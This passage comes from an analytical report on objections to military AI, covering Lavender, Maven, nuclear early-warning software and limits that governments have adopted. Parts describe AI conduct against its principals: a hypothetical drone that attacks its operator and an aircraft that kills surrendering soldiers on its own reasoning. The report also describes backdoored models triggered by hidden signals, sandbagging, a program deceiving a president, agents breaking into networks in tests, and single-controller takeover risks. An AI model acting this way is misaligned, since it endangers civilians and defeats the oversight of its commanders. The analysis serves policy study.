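Following the dignity argument may lead to more deaths. Suppose human crews wrongly kill ten civilians in every 100 attacks, and an autonomous weapon would kill six. Someone who rejects the weapon on grounds of dignity has to accept four more deaths per 100 attacks. Heyns replies that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would not. He also argues that leaders who can fight without risking their own troops may go to war more readily, so total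 deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. The second reply may well be correct, but it is a prediction about politics and would apply to any weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger.

It is also unclear why the dignity objection should apply only to AI. A landmine doesn't weigh anyone's life either, and Heyns says this is one reason states banned landmines. Artillery is a harder case for him, because the crew decides to fire but often doesn't know who will die. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) rejects the idea that machines make such decisions at all, and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". On this view, the people who build and use a weapon are the ones who kill.

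Asaro (2012) bases the autonomy argument on law in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, and to attack only when necessary. Asaro argues that these rules presuppose human judgement and, together with the right to life, imply a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that the particular attack is legitimate.

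Asaro wants that person to make a "considered and informed decision". This standard could apply to much more than autonomous weapons. The reviews in Gaza that officers described would fail it, because an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is a man has hardly made a considered decision about whether to kill him.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, opposes some autonomous weapons on several grounds. ICRC (2022) recommends banning those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, mainly because such weapons may strike indiscriminately. It also recommends, for ethical and legal reasons, banning autonomous weapons that target people. An ICRC representative told Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation isn't seeking to ban all autonomous weapons.

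The legal difficulty, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), is that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for treaty talks, gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon launched while the bus is a lawful target might strike after the bus has stopped being one. A missile or a warship is a safer target because it doesn't become civilian in this way.

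Some of these legal reasons would weaken if the technology improved. For example, the ICRC fears that weapons would attack wounded or surrendering soldiers. A weapon that always recognised them would remove that reason for a ban, but not the ethical one.

### The responsibility gap

Another version of the autonomy argument is about who would answer for a machine's crimes. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has identified them correctly and attacks with full knowledge of the situation, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

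Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame and rejects them all:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong people. If it also learns from experience, they can't control what it eventually does, much as parents can't control their adult children.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft into battle. But the more freely it chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
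- The machine can't be responsible unless punishing it would make sense, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but who are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and that using these weapons would therefore be wrong.

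Several philosophers think the responsibility gap can be closed. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility among many people. Heyns lists practical measures, such as naming the responsible person before each use and recording what the weapon does.

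These proposals would ensure that somebody faces the consequences, which could make armed forces more careful, but they answer Sparrow's point about fairness less well. A minister who signs a blank cheque is like an insurer that pays for an accident it didn't cause. Whether that is enough depends on what responsibility is for, and Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that researchers often talk past each other because they don't state their assumptions about such questions.

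Errors alone don't create the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes. He accepts that a weapon that sometimes kills the wrong people may be like long-range artillery, which can also miss its target. The commander who orders the weapon's use is responsible for the results. Sparrow's imagined aircraft is different because it acts on its own reasons, which makes this case closer to loss of control than to a targeting mistake.

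Sparrow does extend the problem to decision support. He asks whether a fighter pilot is still responsible when a display wrongly marks another aircraft as hostile and the pilot has seconds to act. If the pilot had no way to check, it seems fairer to blame the officials who approved the display without adequate tests, in which case someone is still responsible.

### How could an armed force lose control of its AI?

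In 2023, news outlets reported that a simulated drone had attacked its human operator because he interfered with its objective. The US Air Force said the next day that the story was only a thought experiment. It still illustrates the loss-of-control argument, because the imagined fault was in the drone's objective, which a better camera would not have fixed.

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) applies the argument to a whole armed force. Today an order such as "take this island" passes through many officers, who break it into smaller orders. Any of them can question an order, delay it or, in rare cases, refuse. Automation removes these people. The US Air Force, for example, is developing drones that follow a single crewed aircraft, replacing human wingmen who could have refused an order. Software could later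 coordinate the drones, and other software could coordinate those programs, until a few people or programs controlled most of the force.

An enemy hacker, a general planning a coup or a misaligned AI system would then need to control only those few positions. For example, if five separate controllers ran an armed force and an attacker had a 10% chance of taking over each one, the chance of taking over all five would be 1 in 100,000, assuming the attempts were independent. If one controller ran everything, the chance would be 1 in 10. Five controllers that run the same software with the same flaw may offer little more protection than one.

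Torges borrows his remedies from nuclear command. Armed forces could authenticate every order, limit how much of the force any one controller can command, and require more than one person to approve a large attack. Subordinates, human or artificial, could also refuse clearly illegal orders. He expects commanders to welcome protection against hackers and misaligned systems but often resist checks on their own orders.

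None of these measures would make a target list more accurate. Some would still limit the damage from ordinary errors, because a faulty program that controls ten drones can do less harm than one that controls 10,000.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that AI could seize military power. As a US Army company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million in equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most American equipment is guarded, offline and operated by people. The armed forces are also slow to replace old technology, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command until 2019.

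This is persuasive about helicopters, but software such as the Maven Smart System spreads much faster. A misaligned system that summarised intelligence might give a commander a false reason to send a helicopter, without having to seize one itself.

There is some evidence that AI agents exceed their limits. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their software unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during tests. Those incidents make loss of control a reasonable concern for military networks, but they don't show that a system could take command of an army. The evidence that AI makes mistakes in military work is much more direct.

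### A target list and a missile warning

The Lavender software scored people in Gaza as possible fighters, and according to Israeli officers, about one in ten of the people it marked were not. Perfect accuracy would have removed those errors, and with them the case against Lavender's reliability, but other objections would have remained. The Conversation quotes an intelligence officer who found the bombing easier with Lavender because "the machine did it coldly". Someone concerned about dignity could object to that even if every target had been a fighter.

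Real human approval would have helped with both problems, because an officer who studied each file would have caught some of the mistakes and made a genuine decision about each person. The loss-of-control argument barely applies, because Lavender produced scores and nobody has suggested that it had aims of its own. That argument would become relevant if a more capable successor also gathered the evidence, wrote the case against each person and scheduled the attack.

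Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data to warn a president of a nuclear missile attack. The unreliability argument is that the program may report an attack that isn't happening. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asks what Stanislav Petrov would have done in 1983 if he had faced dozens of simultaneous, highly confident alerts instead of one. Perfect accuracy would remove this worry. Human approval would reduce it only if the president's advisers had time to check the alerts against other evidence.

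The autonomy argument hardly applies to this warning program. Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's authority over the weapons, from NC3, the wider system that supports it. A warning program is part of NC3 and leaves the president's authority intact.

The autonomy argument would apply to a machine that could order a launch by itself, but much of the moral objection would still be to the weapon. Sparrow says that when anyone uses a weapon of mass destruction, nobody takes responsibility for who in particular lives or dies. That would be equally true if a president gave the order. The stronger reason to keep a person in charge is that the person might notice a false alarm, which is an argument about reliability.

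Loss of control is the hardest objection to answer with human approval. If a capable, misaligned program prepared everything the president saw, the president could decide carefully and still be deceived. A radar feed that bypassed the program would protect against both deception and ordinary error, so in this case the loss-of-control and unreliability arguments support the same remedy.

### Where the objections overlap

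Automation bias links the unreliability argument to the one about autonomy, which is why Khlaaf calls the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial. But a low rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped thinking, since a careful reviewer would also reject few of an accurate system's recommendations.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, write that automation bias "substitutes deference for judgement". They also worry that commanders will lose the intuition they develop through practice, and that officers who rely on the same models will all miss the same things. Better models wouldn't necessarily solve this, because good advice gives a commander less reason to practise.

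Campaigners often combine arguments about reliability and dignity. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns in one passage that AI may misidentify civilians, that soldiers may defer to it, and that turning people into data points could make soldiers less sensitive to killing. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch extends the case to policing, where it expects governments will also use autonomous weapons.

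Combining the arguments is sensible if each can stand alone. A government that doesn't accept the claim about dignity may still accept the one about civilian deaths. But when a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, the unreliability argument supports using it, while the dignity argument still opposes it. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* at least makes clear which argument should prevail, because it advocates putting dignity first.

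Sabotage can make unreliability look like loss of control. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it would direct an attack at friendly forces when it received a hidden signal. The model would be pursuing the attacker's aims rather than its own, but as with a misaligned model, a good test record would not show that it was safe.

A model could also have both problems, since one that quietly did worse work on tasks it had doubts about would be unreliable and misaligned.

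### Accurate systems and unlawful policies

A fourth complaint is that an accurate system that does exactly what its users want can help a government kill people it has no right to kill. Heyns feared that precise autonomous weapons would attract governments that wanted to assassinate people abroad or crush protests at home. He cited the observation that robots don't question their commanders or stage coups, which would reassure both lawful governments and dictators.

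This complaint would still apply if the system were perfectly accurate. It would also apply if a human approved the attacks, as long as that person supported the policy, and it grows stronger as systems become more capable, because a better system can find more victims. The earlier calculation about Lavender showed that even with a perfect target list, most of the deaths in Gaza could have resulted from the rules on whom to bomb and how many civilian deaths to accept. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is of the same kind.

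The complaint also shows that Torges's paper covers two different dangers. Making AI more obedient would reduce the danger from misaligned systems, which disobey their commanders, but it would increase the danger of a coup, which is easier when the system obeys whoever controls it.

Courts, legislatures and military lawyers are the usual protection against unlawful orders, but they may act too late. Developers could also build AI that refuses such orders. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, points out that somebody would have to turn the law into instructions for the AI, and that even legal orders can produce intolerable results. The AI could also mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one. If that happened during an attack, soldiers could die, and commanders would call the system unreliable.

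### What critics gain and lose by arguing from unreliability

The unreliability argument is easier to make to people who disagree about ethics. No commander wants a weapon that hits the wrong target, whatever he thinks about human dignity. ARI accepts that autonomy has military advantages, such as working when communications fail. But it wants Congress to require some human involvement in lethal decisions, and presents this as a way to preserve military effectiveness. It argues that current AI is most fragile in the same conditions that make autonomy most useful. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund Cummings's paper, so part of the military seems to want to hear about such problems.

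Critics who use the unreliability argument can also make practical requests, such as an error rate, a test or more time for review. A government can grant any of these without settling which decisions a machine may make. Steckler thinks dangers of this sort are an "easier sell" to officials than an AI takeover, and that many of the solutions would help against both.

Biddle complains that fear of rogue AI has distracted the industry and the press from the false report about the Chinese ship, which AI produced under direct human supervision. He is right that the false report is a much more concrete case. But he doesn't show that people would have paid it more attention if they had worried less about rogue AI, and the incidents he considers overblown were also failures of testing and supervision.

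The main drawback of the unreliability argument is that people can later use it to justify the systems it now opposes. A critic who says that a weapon is unacceptable because it misidentifies 10% of targets can be asked what rate would be acceptable. Heyns notes that if autonomous weapons came to follow the laws of war better than soldiers, armed forces might have an obligation to use them, much as some human rights groups have urged armies to use precision bombs. Someone who cares only about wrongful deaths would welcome this result, but someone who also cares about dignity would see it as a defeat that years of campaigning about error rates might have helped to bring about.

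Secrecy also makes the unreliability argument harder to support, because critics need evidence of errors and armed forces hold most of it. An outsider can make the dignity argument without classified test results, since it doesn't depend on how accurate a weapon is.

A weakness of the autonomy argument is that a government can satisfy it on paper by having someone approve each attack. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons explicitly excludes decision-support systems, which IAPS calls a neglected source of risk. A ban limited to autonomous weapons would not have applied to Lavender, Maven's recommendation of the school in Minab, or the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

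## What limits have governments adopted, and do they answer the objection?

Most of the limits governments have adopted concern machines that act without a person. These limits do much less about software that gives people bad advice or wrong information, which contributed to most of the errors described so far. An older duty in the laws of war covers all of these errors, but it is vague and hard to enforce.

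A rule's value depends on which errors it could prevent. An error can do harm in three ways:

- A machine acts alone, as when a Patriot in automatic mode fired at a missile that didn't exist.
- A person approves bad advice, as Israeli officers reportedly did when they spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender.
- Bad information enters earlier, as when an old record listed the school in Minab as part of a naval facility.

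### American rules on targeting

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. According to the news site MilitarySpot, it is meant to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" in any decision to use force. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

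The directive covers weapons, so it largely excludes software that proposes targets to an officer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system too. That could bring Maven under the directive, but a single review before the software enters service wouldn't be enough, because suppliers replace their models every few months. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also finds a gap in the definitions, but would rather update them than start again.

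A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the memorandum is meant to ensure that AI systems in service are "robust, steerable, controllable". The memorandum also orders the rapid adoption of the most advanced models from several suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says agencies must end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier that thinks its model is unfit for a task can still warn the Pentagon, but it risks losing the contract if it insists on a restriction, as Anthropic did.

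The government's own testers therefore matter more, but there are now fewer of them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He considered some of its work redundant, and the armed services do run most tests themselves. But the office checks those tests and reports to Congress, and it found the training of Patriot crews inadequate. The smaller office now has to oversee tests of models that the Pentagon wants in use within 30 days of release.

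### The laws of war

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but requires its own legal reviews of weapons. A review can stop an unreliable weapon, because a weapon that can't be aimed at a military target is illegal. It is less clear whether software that only ranks targets needs a review. A lawyer who approved such software couldn't know that one of its records would be wrong five years later.

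The protocol's duty to verify targets is much broader. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, whether the suggestion came from a program, a colleague or an old list. A defender of current practice can argue that this duty already covers every error in this debate, and in principle it does, but what is feasible depends on time and staff, which commanders partly control. An army that approves 1,000 targets in a day leaves itself less time to check each one, and may then claim that it had no time. Outsiders also can't judge what was feasible when the records are secret, as they still are for Minab.

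### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have negotiated over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts met for 30 days over three years to work on a set of possible rules, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

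An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), comes close to turning the unreliability argument into law. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should test the weapons in realistic simulations, limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and prevent automation bias as far as possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause on automation bias.

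However, the draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. It would require states to guard against automation bias in the people who command such weapons, but not in an officer approving names generated by Lavender, who is at least as exposed to it.

Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important paragraphs to be deleted at the last minute, but it still wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The ICRC had judged in August that the draft was a strong enough basis for one. Russia saw no need for new restrictions. It argued that existing law already applies, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

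UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed formal negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

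The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Russia had made a more specific objection in 2024. It opposed using words such as "predictability" and "reliability" in international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them. States can easily evade vague terms, but engineers routinely define reliability as a failure rate under stated conditions, and a treaty could require each state to set such a rate and test for it.

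### Wider resolutions and declarations

The UN General Assembly has also addressed military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, though its resolutions don't bind states. A 2024 resolution invited governments' views on military AI in general. A 2025 resolution led to informal exchanges on topics that included AI for targeting and decision-making. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, calls those exchanges inconclusive. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball also describes a voluntary declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, whose published version dropped an earlier passage on human control of nuclear weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center notes that the Trump administration hasn't withdrawn the declaration but seems to pay it little attention.

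### Congress and AI targeting

A congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 dealt directly with decision-support systems. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or an AI company. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

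The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that can hold hearings but can't pass legislation. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Those officials have the records that the September witnesses lacked.

### Nuclear pledges

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. The Arms Control Association's list includes nothing from Israel or North Korea. The wording differs in an important way:

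| Country | Commitment | Covers the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 summit document with the same wording | Yes |
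| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) | No |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) | Unclear |

The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 was an achievement because it committed two rivals to the principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a president who launched nuclear missiles because of a false AI-generated warning would not have violated that principle.

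The American law is narrower than the American pledge. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons, so it concerns what happens after the president decides. A 2023 bill, which never became law, was also aimed at machines acting alone. It would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

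On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted to urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies on AI in nuclear command. The resolution asks them to affirm that these systems will remain under human control and oversight and won't "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It also asks them to put this principle into practice. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to do that, and of no agreed guidelines on which AI tools they may use.

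### How the rules compare

The table applies each rule to the three kinds of error:

| Rule | Machine acts alone | Person approves bad advice | Bad information enters earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Covered | Mostly outside its scope | Mostly outside its scope |
| Legal review of weapons | Covered | Disputed | Rarely detectable at review |
| Duty to verify targets | Covered | Covered, if a check was "feasible" | Covered, if a check was "feasible" |
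| UN draft of December 2025 | Covered, if states adopt it | Not covered | Covers only data for autonomous weapons |
| Biden–Xi statement and Section 1638 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nuclear pledges that include "informing" | Covered | Covered in words | Covered in words |
| 2025 UN resolution on nuclear command | Covered, but not binding | Partly | Partly |

The pledges on "informing" a decision are the most promising of the newer commitments, but they don't specify what a person must check. Central Command's changes to Maven after Minab address bad information more directly, but they are one command's practice, and a later commander could abandon them.

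### Proposals for nuclear command

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to build "firebreaks" into their systems. Warning software would have no physical connection to launch authority, which would stop a machine from acting alone. States would also not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either before or during a war, so that a leader couldn't approve a bad list from a program. They would give an international group of experts regular reports on the AI tools they use. He also wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would leave more time to discover that a warning was false. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for security agreements that turn human control from a broad principle into working safeguards.

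Speed is the main argument against keeping AI out of targeting. A president may have only minutes to choose among war plans. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that software could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of each option, which might allow a more careful choice than is possible today. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that a list of options written by an algorithm would distort the choice. Both could be right, since a program might estimate deaths well and still leave out the best option. If leaders didn't plan to retaliate within minutes, they would have time to ask human advisers and would need the software less.

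An agreement to exclude certain software would be harder to verify than a freeze on missile launchers, which Kimball notes countries could monitor from a distance. Nobody can photograph a language model on a closed network, and a state could install one the day after an inspection, so the agreement would rest largely on trust. But some safeguards are worth having even if a rival cheats. For example, a country that keeps a radar feed separate from its AI system lowers its own risk of believing a false alarm.

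The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes fail-safe reviews, which each country could conduct by itself. Independent experts would periodically examine nuclear systems for ways an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. Isabelle Williams argues that these reviews must now include AI, because older ones may have assumed that systems behave as designed and that tests can validate them. This is the proposal best suited to finding bad information, since reviewers could trace a warning from sensor to president and check where AI had altered it.

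Secrecy limits what the reviews can achieve. A government can ignore the findings without the public knowing, and a rival has no reason to be reassured by a report it can't read. Few people have the expertise to conduct the reviews. Williams observes that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review every few years would also miss models introduced and replaced between reviews, so each major software change would need its own smaller review.

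In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended discussing AI's effect on crisis stability with China and Russia, and Kimball still wants direct talks with each. Officials could start by agreeing on what "human control" covers, which would reveal much less than describing their warning systems. They could also agree to report malfunctions to each other quickly, although in a crisis the other side might suspect a trick.

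### Proposals for ordinary targeting

A minimum review time would make it harder to approve a target after a glance. The added work seems modest for planned strikes. At the Iran war's early pace of about 340 targets a day, checking each for half an hour would take 170 hours a day, the work of about 15 people on 12-hour shifts. The objection about speed is stronger for a missile launcher that may drive away in five minutes, so a sensible rule would exempt urgent targets and self-defence. Commanders might then call more targets urgent, which is a reason to record and count the exemptions.

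More review time alone wouldn't have saved the school in Minab, because a reviewer could have spent half an hour looking at the same outdated record. The rule would also have to specify what to check, such as when someone last confirmed the building's use and whether a second source supports the record.

Disclosing error rates would help Congress and commanders judge whether the software is fit for use. Armed forces can fairly object that an enemy who learned that a program misses vehicles under netting would hide more vehicles that way. They could give the details to cleared members of Congress or an independent tester, and publish only an overall rate. That rate would mean little unless someone investigated a random sample of targets, including strikes that nobody had complained about. With 300 investigations, they could estimate a 5% error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Investigators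 might struggle to reach many of the sites during a war, but satellite images, public records and later interviews could settle some cases.

Khlaaf and colleagues' proposal to separate military AI from commercial models conflicts with the June memorandum's order to adopt more of them. The best argument for separation is that an enemy could poison a commercial model's training data. Separation would have done less to prevent the known errors. Lavender wasn't a commercial foundation model, and the record of the school was wrong before any model processed it. Separation might have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship if the chatbot was commercial, but so might a rule requiring someone to check every such report against the original intelligence before sending it on.
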